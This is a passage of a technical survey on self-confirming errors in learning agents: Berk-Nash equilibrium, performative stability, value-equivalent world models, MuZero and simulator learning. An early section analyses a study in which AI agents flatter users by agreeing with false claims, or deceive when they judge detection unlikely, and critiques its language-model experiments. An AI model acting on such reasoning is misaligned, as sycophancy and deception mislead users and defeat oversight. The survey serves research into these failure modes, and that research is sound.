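Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees fits $\theta = 0.6$, which implies that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Now suppose it corrects users in a random 10% of its replies. The best fit becomes 0.55, and the agent still prefers to agree, even though users approve of 90% of the corrections in its records. It would come to prefer correcting only if more than 20% of its replies were corrections. An agent with a separate estimate for each type of reply would learn the truth after a modest number of corrections. Random exploration is therefore a much weaker remedy when the agent's model prevents it from using the results.

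If both approval rates are below one half, each habit produces data that favour the other. Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists in this case, by which they mean none where the agent always does the same thing. Esponda and Pouzo's definition also allows the agent to mix the two habits. With approval rates of 20% for agreement and 40% for correction, agreeing a quarter of the time is an equilibrium.

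Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to made-up facts by replacing agreement with fluent falsehood and correction with truth. Deception gets a model of its own. An honest action pays 10, while a deceptive one pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if somebody detects it. Deception is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 0.45. The agent can believe only in probabilities within a fixed interval:

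- If the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, the agent always deceives. Even if detection is 80% likely, it expects at least 80 from each attempt and gets −60 on average.
- If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and the true risk is above 0.45, honesty can last because the agent never tests its fear of detection. This is an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium if the true risk lies in the interval.
- If the interval runs from 0.9 to 1, the agent is always honest, even if nobody ever detects deception.

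The paper therefore recommends building agents that can't believe the risk of detection is low, which would deliberately create a lasting pessimistic error. The approach works in the model because the designer knows in advance which action is deceptive. A real agent has countless possible actions, and one that overestimated the risk of all of them would do very little.

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a score of 1 with probability $p_S$ if it had agreed or $p_H$ if it had corrected the user, and 0 otherwise. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with the language model's weights fixed and the last ten rounds shown in the prompt.

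The results resembled the theoretical map. Across the six models, corrections dominated where only correction had a high approval rate, results varied widely where both rates were high, and switching was most frequent where both were low. But a player could produce a similar pattern with a much simpler rule, repeating a reply that has just scored 1 and switching after a 0. With both approval rates at 10%, this player would switch 90% of the time without any belief about whether users prefer agreement. So we can't conclude from the experiment that the language models combine agreement and accuracy into one number, and ten remembered rounds are weak evidence of where long training would lead.

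The deception experiment is even weaker evidence. The overconfident agent's instructions described it as optimistic, putting the risk below 10%, and rarely changing its mind after failures. It then chose the risky action almost every time, even when detection was certain. The cautious agent had the opposite instructions and almost never chose that action. These results show that the language models followed their instructions, not that training gives them such fixed beliefs.

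The mathematics shows that making honesty more rewarding than agreement may not be enough for an agent with this flaw. The claim that language models have this flaw is an assumption. The threshold of one half follows from a second assumption, that the two approval probabilities add up to one.

### Computing the equilibria

Finding a Berk-Nash equilibrium is harder when actions affect later states. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study decision processes that never end. They weight the misfit by the long-run share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. They prove that an equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, every state keeps recurring under every policy and the misfit is convex in the parameters.

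With a finite list of candidate models, one can check each of them in turn:

1. Find a policy that is optimal in the candidate model, which is a linear programming problem.
2. Calculate how often that policy takes each action in each state of the real environment.
3. Compare the misfit of all the candidates at those frequencies. If none fits better than the original candidate, that candidate and its policy form an equilibrium.

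(The conditions that Zhu and Han print for this check leave out the requirement that the policy be optimal, although their proof relies on it.)

A small change in the model can make the optimal policy jump from one action to another, which makes the search unstable. Zhu and Han therefore add a reward for randomness. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's value in the model, including future rewards for randomness, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the randomness reward. These probabilities change smoothly with the model. The method scores each candidate model by its misfit on the data that its own policy generates, and learns by trial and error which candidate scores best.

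The candidate with the best score need not be an equilibrium, although Zhu and Han claim that it is one in the version without the randomness reward. The seller's problem shows how it can fail to be one. Of all pairs of a belief and a policy that is optimal under it, the pair with the lowest misfit is the belief $a = 40$, $b = 10/3$ with a price of 2 every day. But if she always charges 2, a slope of 3 fits her data better. This happens because the score lets the policy change with the model, while an equilibrium requires the best fit to the data from a fixed policy.

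Their experiment can't detect this problem. It uses three states, two actions and four candidate models, each a blend of the true model with 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% noise. The candidate with the least noise fits best whatever the policy. By the end of a 1,500-round run, the algorithm chose that candidate in about 82% of rounds. This shows that it can find a best model, but not that it can handle cases where the best model depends on the agent's behaviour.

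### Are large neural networks misspecified?

A large neural network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, so it is unlikely to have the robot's problem, where the software can't store the reward. Berk-Nash equilibrium describes only the on-path errors that remain after plenty of data and training.

A larger network doesn't help if an important input is missing. Sargent's government could replace its straight line with a network of any size and still make the same forecast if the network were given only inflation and not the public's expectations. The same can happen to a robot or a chatbot if people respond to its behaviour in ways its inputs don't capture.

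Designers also limit which models are available. A frozen simulator, like the one in which *Physical Canvas* trains its robot policies, is an extreme case. It has only one candidate model, which is therefore the best fit to any data, so every policy that is optimal in the simulator is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Even a network that keeps learning may have too little capacity to predict everything in a video. Its training loss depends mostly on common situations, so it may keep making large errors in rare ones.

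Xu and colleagues cite evidence that language models have internal representations of space, time and board positions, and argue that these representations are simplified. But a simplified model can still represent approval and truth separately. Engineers could test for misspecification by checking whether on-path errors shrink with more data, a larger network or additional inputs. If the errors shrink with more data alone, the network was not misspecified in the relevant sense.

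Flexibility also has a drawback. The seller's line was wrong, but it made her data about one price affect her forecast for the other. A network that can fit each situation separately may make fewer lasting errors on the path but leave room for more of them off it.

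## Performative stability and how it differs

Berk-Nash equilibrium sets conditions on both a policy and a model, while performative stability, a related concept from machine learning, sets them on the model alone. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high risk, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

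### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

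A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{PS}$ only has to do at least as well as any other model on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ generates:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Stability is easy to check by deploying the model, collecting data, and seeing whether retraining finds a better fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data never give a reason to change them. Optimality is much harder to check, since the data from one model generally don't show what would happen after deploying another.

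The stable model and the optimal model can differ even in a very simple case. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$, and the prediction shifts the true probability to $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$. The stable model has $\theta = 0.25$ and correctly predicts 75%. The optimal model has $\theta = 1/3$ and predicts 83%, although the true probability is then 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict.

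### When retraining converges

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In its idealised form, each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model generated, and then deploys it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\beta}$$

The three constants are as follows.

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
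- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. When the parameters or the data point move by 1, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$.
- $c$ is the strong convexity of the loss. At every data point, and in every direction of $\theta$, the loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$. (The paper writes $\gamma$ for this constant, which is also the usual symbol for the discount factor.)

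Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/c$. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is violated. One of the paper's examples works like a traffic forecast. Drivers all stay away if the forecast probability of a jam is one half or more, so there is no jam, but they all come if it is lower, which causes a jam. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. The sensitivity condition fails because the data change abruptly when the forecast crosses one half.

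Better algorithms can't extend the guarantee very far. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once $\varepsilon\beta/c$ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

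In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture generates. In the traffic example, the service could choose at random between forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. The mixture's squared error would be about 0.251, and no single forecast could have an error below 0.25 on the same data. The mixture is therefore almost stable, although neither forecast would help a driver.

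Their theorem concerns *regret*, the amount by which a learner's total loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same data. If a learning algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero, a uniform mixture of the models it has deployed becomes stable, no matter how the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also makes no assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, and needs exponentially fewer deployments.

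### The stable models of the bridge

Each data point for a world model is a transition. Deploying the model changes which state-action pairs the agent samples, but not how the environment responds to them. The bank's prediction, by contrast, changes the applicant's actual risk of default.

This kind of shift is harmless as long as every input keeps a positive frequency. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that if a model can fit each input separately, changing how often the inputs appear doesn't change the best prediction for any of them. Random exploration keeps every input's frequency positive, but a robot that never crosses the bridge doesn't.

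To find all the stable models, suppose the robot's predicted reward for the corridor is fixed at the correct value of 6. The robot learns only $\theta$, its predicted reward for the bridge, by minimising squared error on the trips it makes.

If $\theta$ is above 6, the robot crosses and receives 10, so the only stable value in this range is 10. If $\theta$ is below 6, it takes the corridor, and its error is zero whatever it predicts for the bridge. No other value fits the data better, so every value below 6 is stable. (At exactly 6, the answer depends on how the robot breaks ties.)

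The uniqueness theorem does not rule out these blind spots because its conditions don't hold. The loss on a corridor trip doesn't vary with $\theta$, so $c$ is zero and no sensitivity is low enough. The data also jump from one route to the other when $\theta$ passes 6.

The loss at a single data point is often flat. Farina and Perdomo note that squared loss and log loss are convex but not strongly convex at each point, so the theorem does not cover even a robot that regularly tries both routes. That robot's average loss still curves upwards in $\theta$ because some of its data come from the bridge, whereas the average loss of a robot that never crosses the bridge is as flat as its loss on a single trip.

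An engineer could add the missing curvature with a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ on the loss. On corridor trips, only the penalty then depends on $\theta$, so training sets $\theta$ to 0. On bridge trips, the best value is $10/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the stable models are 0 and about 9.1, so the robot can still get stuck in the corridor. With $\lambda = 1$, training on bridge trips gives a prediction of 5, which sends the robot back to the corridor, and the next round of training gives 0. The only stable model is then 0, which is a blind spot. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria, as it does here.

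Mixtures of models don't solve the problem either. A robot that predicts 4 for the bridge in every round has zero loss on its own trips, so its regret is also zero and it is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense. Their theorem needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model, but regret compares models only on data the learner has collected.

### Why the optimal model can be a bad goal

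If stability allows blind spots, it may seem better to look for the performatively optimal model. Suppose the bridge again pays 12 on dry days and 4 on icy ones, with one day in four icy. The average is still 10, but even a robot that predicts 10 has an average squared error of 12. The corridor always pays 6. The performative risk is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \theta < 6 \\ 12 + (10-\theta)^2 & \text{if } \theta > 6 \end{cases}$$

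Every optimal model is below 6. The robot predicts best by never crossing, but it gives up 4 on each trip. Without the noise, the true model would also have a risk of zero, so the criterion could not distinguish it from the blind spots.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering performative risk. *Learning* fits the current data better, while *steering* moves the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. Predicting 4 for the noisy bridge, instead of its true value of 10, would raise the error on the current bridge trips from 12 to 48. The error would then fall to zero once the robot stopped crossing, so all of the improvement would come from steering.

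Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under strong convexity, stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/c$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But the bound doesn't limit the distance when $c$ is zero. On the noisy bridge, the stable model at 10 is more than 4 away from every optimal one.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The bridge example suggests that developers comparing world models should test them all on the same trips, including some over the bridge. Ranking them instead by their prediction error on the trips each one produces will favour models that keep the agent on predictable routes.

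Another option is to change the objective. If the loss is the negative of the reward, any prediction above 6 is optimal, because the robot then crosses and earns 10 on average. The model may still be inaccurate, but the robot's policy is the best available.

### When the environment reacts to the policy

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose policy changes the environment itself. A recommendation system can change its users' habits, for example, and a self-driving car can change how pedestrians behave. The transition probabilities and rewards then depend on the policy, so they become $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$. Let $V^{\pi'}_{\pi}$ be the value of following $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ brings about. A policy $\pi$ is performatively stable if

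$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_{\pi}$$

and performatively optimal if it maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$.

In an environment that doesn't react, both definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. The robot in the corridor therefore has a performatively stable model but not a performatively stable policy. The test for models uses only the data the robot collects, while the test for policies uses the real environment, including the bridge.

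A stable policy can be worse than an optimal one. In an example from the paper, adapted here to the robot's two routes, the robot crosses the bridge with probability $p$. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon p$ for the bridge and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon p$ for the corridor, perhaps because pedestrians follow the robot onto the bridge. Always taking the corridor is stable, since both routes then have a reward of $\tfrac12$. But crossing the bridge a quarter of the time raises the average reward to $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$. The robot can miss this gain even if its estimates of both current rewards are exact, because it doesn't account for how its policy changes them. Sargent's government similarly failed to account for how its policy changed the public's expectations.

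Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation converges to a stable solution if the environment reacts smoothly and the objective includes a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared occupancies (here without the factor $1-\gamma$). The penalty must satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\, S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how fast rewards and transitions change with occupancy. Even with one state, fixed transitions, $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda$ must exceed 2,400. At that strength, an agent choosing between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 0 would take the better one about 50.002% of the time. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a smaller penalty might work in practice.

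Unlike a penalty on the model's parameters, this penalty spreads the agent's visits across all its actions, which leaves fewer blind spots but lowers its reward. When the agent has to learn from samples, Mandal and colleagues also assume that the occupancies overlap, because the agent can observe the changed environment only through its current policy. That assumption excludes the case of a robot that never crosses the bridge.

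More recent work drops the smoothness assumption and allows mixtures of policies. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measures how far a mixture $\mu$ is from stability by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_{s} w(s) \sum_a \big(\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big]$$

with $Q^\pi$ taken in the environment that $\pi$ brings about. For *global* stability, $w(s)$ is the share of time that the alternative policy $\pi'$ would spend in state $s$. For *local* stability, it is the share that the deployed policy $\pi$ spends there.

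Local stability can therefore miss mistakes in states the agent never visits. Suppose the bridge has a gate, and the robot's policy is to take the corridor but to turn back if it ever reaches the gate. Going to the gate looks pointless, because the robot would turn back. Turning back is a mistake, but the robot spends no time at the gate, so the mistake has zero weight. The policy is locally stable even if every value is calculated from the true environment.

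Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability no matter how the environment reacts. When the algorithm learns from samples, it tries every action in the states it has visited, so it must be able to restart the environment from a chosen state and action. It would discover an unused bridge one step from the depot, but it could miss a bridge behind the gate.

Sometimes no policy is globally stable, even if mixtures of policies are allowed. Mandal's example is a chain of stages with two actions at each. One action is safe at every stage and the other is risky, and the environment chooses which one is safe so as to hurt the deployed policy. With ten stages and a 20% risk at each, an agent that chooses at random at each stage survives 35% of the time. If each action is the safe one half the time, a policy that always takes the first action would survive 55% of the time. The random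 policy is therefore not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable either.

If the transition probabilities stay within $\varepsilon_P$ of some fixed reference, a different algorithm reduces the global gap to at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, this bound is 9, while the maximum value of any policy is 10.

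Mandal also argues that a gap proportional to $\varepsilon_P$ is unavoidable for an agent that sees rewards only for the pairs it visits. In the example, one of $K$ actions is slightly better than the rest as long as the agent uses it less than half the time. But the theorem covers only agents with at most $K/(24\varepsilon_P^2)$ episodes of experience, or about 8,300 with 20 actions and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$. Only one state in the example offers a real choice, so local and global stability coincide, and an agent with enough data can close the gap. The example therefore shows only that finding a rarely used action can take a lot of data.

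### The three equilibria compared

Performative stability of a model places no condition on the policy. The rule that turns the model into a policy is part of the distribution map, and it could be a bad rule. If the rule always picks a policy that is optimal in the model, and the loss is the negative log probability of what happened, then a stable model and its policy form a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If, in addition, one of the candidate models is true, they form a self-confirming pair.

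The reverse does not always hold. The seller with the wrong demand curve had a Berk-Nash equilibrium only because she could mix two prices that were equally good under her model. A distribution map assigns a single distribution to each model, so she has no stable model unless her rule for breaking ties happens to produce the equilibrium mixture.

| Concept | What it requires of the policy | What it requires of the model | What it allows off the path |
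|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming pair | Optimal in the model | Exact on the policy's path | Any error that leaves the policy optimal in the model |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | Optimal given a belief about the best-fitting models | Fits the policy's data at least as well as any other candidate | Any error in the best-fitting models that leaves the policy optimal |
| Performatively stable model | Nothing beyond following from the model by a fixed rule | Has the lowest loss of all candidates on the data its deployment generates | Any error that leaves the model a best fit to the data it generates |

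## Models built to be accurate only where decisions depend on them

Some researchers leave errors in a world model on purpose. A robot's camera records the leaves moving beside a bridge as well as the ice on it, and a network of limited size that has to predict every pixel may use much of its capacity on the leaves. Designers can instead aim from the start for a model like that of the worker who fitted a straight line to her taxes, which was false but still led her to choose the right income.

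It is hard to say which errors are harmless, because that depends on which decisions the agent might make. If the designer considers only the decisions the agent makes now, the model can end up with the same blind spots as a self-confirming pair.

### Value equivalence

A planning agent uses its model mostly for one calculation, the *Bellman update*. Given a policy $\pi$ and an estimate $v$ of what each state is worth, the agent adds the expected reward for the next step to the discounted worth of the state that follows:

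$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

Repeating the update brings $v$ closer and closer to the true value $V^\pi$. Let $\hat T_\pi$ be the same update with the model's $\hat P$ and $\hat r$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ and a chosen set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

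$$\hat T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The model can be wrong about the leaves if they affect neither the reward nor any $v$ in the set.

Each policy or function the designer adds constrains the model further, so fewer models qualify. Suppose the rewards are known and there are 10 states and 4 actions. A table of transition probabilities then has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ sufficiently different policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most $|S|(|S||A| - mk)$ of them free, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Four policies that each always take a different action, together with ten independent functions, reduce the limit to zero, leaving only the true model. With a single policy, the limit stays at 300 or more, however many functions the designer adds. So a model that only has to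 be right about a policy of taking the corridor can predict anything for the bridge.

The paper compares value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers tightly limited the models' capacity, which shows that a small model benefits from leaving out the right details. The experiments don't test what happens when the agent's own policy selects the data, because the training data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random and so left none out.

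Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had proposed a closely related method, *value-aware model learning*, in 2017. Rawat gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat P) = \sup_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \big\| \hat P V - P V \big\|_{\mu}$$

where $PV$ is the expected worth of the next state and $\mu$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The loss takes the worst case over $\mathcal{V}$ because the designer doesn't know in advance which value function the agent will end up with. In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's current value estimate. This is easier to compute, but it ties the model to what the agent values at the moment. In both versions $\mu$ sets the weights, so a pair that is missing from the data has no effect on the loss.

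Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. A model is *properly* value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value in every state:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi) = \{\hat m : \hat V^{\pi} = V^{\pi} \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

Many different models can meet this condition even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. In one such model of a four-room maze, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze did not allow, but every policy had its true value because the errors balanced out.

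If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee fails if $\Pi$ omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one. The model could then assign it any value, and a planner using the model might not choose it.

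### Merging two kinds of morning

Suppose the robot makes one delivery each morning, and half the mornings are icy, at random. The corridor always gives a reward of 6. The bridge gives 10 on a dry morning and 0 on an icy one. Dry and icy mornings look quite different to the robot's camera, but a designer who wants a smaller model merges them into a single state, in which the bridge gives 5 on average. The values below use a discount factor of 0.9.

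| Policy | True value, dry morning | True value, icy morning | Value in the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the corridor | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always cross the bridge | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Cross when dry, take the corridor when icy | 82 | 78 | Not available |

If the designer cares only about the first policy, merging the morning states does no harm, because the merged model gives the corridor its true value every morning. If the set also includes the third policy, no model with a single morning state can work, because it would have to give that state two values, 82 and 78. The robot can't carry out the third policy in the merged model, because that policy requires it to tell the mornings apart. It therefore takes the corridor and loses an average of 2 per delivery.

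Random exploration would not necessarily reveal the loss. Half of the robot's trial crossings pay 10 and half pay nothing, so the merged model's average of 5 is correct, and 5 is less than 6. The robot would have to separate the two kinds of morning again before the crossings could teach it anything. (In that respect the merged model is misspecified.)

### Chosen and self-confirmed blindness

Now suppose the model also merges mornings when the bridge's railing is red with mornings when it is green. The colour affects no reward and no later state that matters, so the model still gives every policy its true value. The designer has deliberately left out a detail that affects no decision the robot could make.

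In training, leaving out the ice can look the same as leaving out a harmless detail. If the robot always takes the corridor, its records contain no crossing on which ice made a difference, and a loss based on the corridor policy is zero whether or not the model distinguishes icy mornings from the others. The omission is *self-confirmed* because accounting for the ice would change the robot's decision, but the robot never tests this while it keeps taking the corridor. Telling the two cases apart requires considering policies the robot isn't following.

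A designer could avoid the confusion by choosing $\Pi$ in advance to include every policy the planner might consider, but there are far too many to check, so a program usually works with the policies that produced its data. When $\Pi$ contains only the current policy $\pi$, the model has to satisfy only $\hat V^\pi = V^\pi$. If $\pi$ is also optimal in the model, the earlier result about self-confirming pairs still holds, and the model undervalues every better policy by at least the reward the agent forgoes by not following it. The proof requires the model to give the right value for the agent's own policy, not to be exact on the path, so an agent can still get stuck with a suboptimal policy when value equivalence replaces accurate prediction.

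It also permits errors on the path. The model could predict a dry morning after every corridor trip, even though half of the recorded mornings were icy. The loss would stay at zero because dry and icy mornings are both worth 60 to a robot that always takes the corridor. An engineer who compared the model's forecasts with the records would find this error at once, but would learn nothing about the bridge.

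### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known program with a model of this kind. According to Rawat, it matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. One of MuZero's networks turns an observation into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third estimates the value of an internal state and suggests a policy for it.

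To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of real play and runs the model through the same actions. At each step, it compares the model's output with three targets: the reward that really followed, an estimate of the value built from later real rewards, and the policy that the program's search recommended. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that no part of the loss applies to the internal states. The state the model predicts therefore doesn't have to match the one the program would compute from what really happened next.

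In 2020 Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero trains on enough policies and functions to roughly cover what planning requires. Their 2021 paper derives a narrower result. With some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, lowering MuZero's loss also lowers a bound on the model's proper value-equivalence error, but only for the one policy that collects the data ($\Pi = \{\pi\}$). Farquhar and colleagues note that the learned dynamics can then depend on the policy, so changing the policy can require a different model even if the environment stays the same.

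Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set by storing past policies with their value functions and adding a loss term for them. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play and no stored transitions, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score. But the agent has already followed all of these policies, so they add no information about actions it has never taken. The method also estimates their values by reweighting recent data, which doesn't work for actions missing from that data.

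Farquhar and colleagues took a different approach. Their program also trains on imagined action sequences, adjusting the model and the value estimates until they agree. One version learned faster than Dyna in small random environments, but two others were useless or harmful. The researchers warn that agreement is not enough, because a model that predicts zero reward everywhere agrees perfectly with a value estimate of zero everywhere. A model that predicts 4 for a bridge whose actual reward is 10 can agree with its value estimates just as well.

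Rawat also cites a problem that Voelcker and colleagues raised in 2025. The usual losses in this family, including MuZero's, are *uncalibrated*, meaning that the model with the lowest loss is not necessarily value-equivalent, even on the agent's own path.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts the value of different policies. They trained MuZero with 30 random seeds on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and with 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they summed the discounted rewards the model predicted for a policy's actions over a limited number of steps, and compared the total with what the same actions earned in the environment.

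The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the data. This limited how much the program could improve its policy by planning. Some of these errors may be due only to rare actions and limited training time, so the study does not prove that the agents were stuck in a self-confirming state. But at least in these three environments, it is evidence against the suggestion that MuZero's training covers most of the policies a planner might want to compare.

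Even so, MuZero with planning did much better throughout training than its policy network alone. He and colleagues offer two reasons why an inaccurate model can coexist with this result. The search also uses the value network, which may account for part of the gain. And the search does not treat all actions equally. At each simulated move it picks the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\, \pi_\theta(a \mid z)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

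where $z$ is the internal state, $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, $c$ is about 1.25, and $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy prior*, the policy that the network suggests. The prior directs the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

This protects the agent from the model's mistakes, but it can also preserve them. Suppose the prior gives the corridor 99% and the bridge 1%, and the search has already simulated 50 moves, all through the corridor. The second term is then about 0.17 for the corridor and 0.09 for the bridge, so the search would choose the corridor again even if the model valued both routes equally. MuZero chooses real actions by how often the search tried them, so if the search stopped then, the robot would have no chance of crossing. (In training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the first move, which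 makes a crossing more likely.) The effect is similar to a pessimistic penalty in offline learning.

Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by providing a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by assessing new plans. If they are right, we can learn little from MuZero's success about whether a value-equivalent model can reveal a better policy that the agent has never followed.

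### Training a simulator against policies that exploit it

A designer can also let an opponent choose the policies. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat the training of a simulator as a game between a player who picks the model and a player who picks the policy whose value the model gets most wrong:

$$\min_{\hat P}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \big| V^{\pi}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi}(s_0) \big|$$

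If the model player could bring this to zero, every policy in $\Pi$ would have its true value in the model from the starting state. That is almost proper value equivalence, and $\Pi$ no longer depends on the agent's current behaviour. The agent could not exploit the model with any policy in the set.

Searching all policies for the worst one usually takes too much computation, so Dann and colleagues replace the opponent with a *critic*, a network that learns to score real next states higher than predicted ones for the same state and action. The gap between the scores measures the prediction's error, and the model trains to reduce it. Their guarantee for the resulting simulator depends on a coverage constant $\kappa$, chosen so that no policy in $\Pi$ visits any state-action pair more than $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the data. If 1% of the recorded trips cross the bridge, a policy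 of always crossing requires $\kappa$ to be at least 100. If none of them cross it, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

The method therefore has to collect the missing data. It defines a second decision problem with the real environment's transitions, in which the reward for each state-action pair is the size of the model's error there. A policy that does well in this problem visits pairs where the error is large, and the data it records is used for training in the next round. The paper proves that the largest value gap of any policy is at most a constant times the best score in this second problem.

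Dann and colleagues call this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, and the large errors a policy finds may be harmless. They use a television showing static as an example of a detail that a simulator should be free to leave out. If the simulator predicted the static badly, the error-seeking policy would earn a reward for watching it, so the practical method loses some of the selectivity that motivated it.

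In a small navigation test of the method, an agent has to cross a plane from left to right. A wall with one narrow gap divides the plane, and a strong wind in and just before the gap pushes the agent downwards. The first data came from random actions at random starting points and contained little about the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic assigned high errors to the wall and the windy passage, the next rounds collected data there, and the final simulator predicted the downward push.

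Dann and colleagues then tested five simulated control tasks, from a pendulum to a running robot. They deliberately included few sensitive situations, such as ground contact and joint limits, in their first dataset. Compared with a standard simulator, theirs reduced the prediction error in those situations by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. The overall average error also fell in four of the tasks. On the pendulum it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. But the standard simulator was trained only on the biased first dataset, while the new method collected extra data where its errors were large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the extra data.

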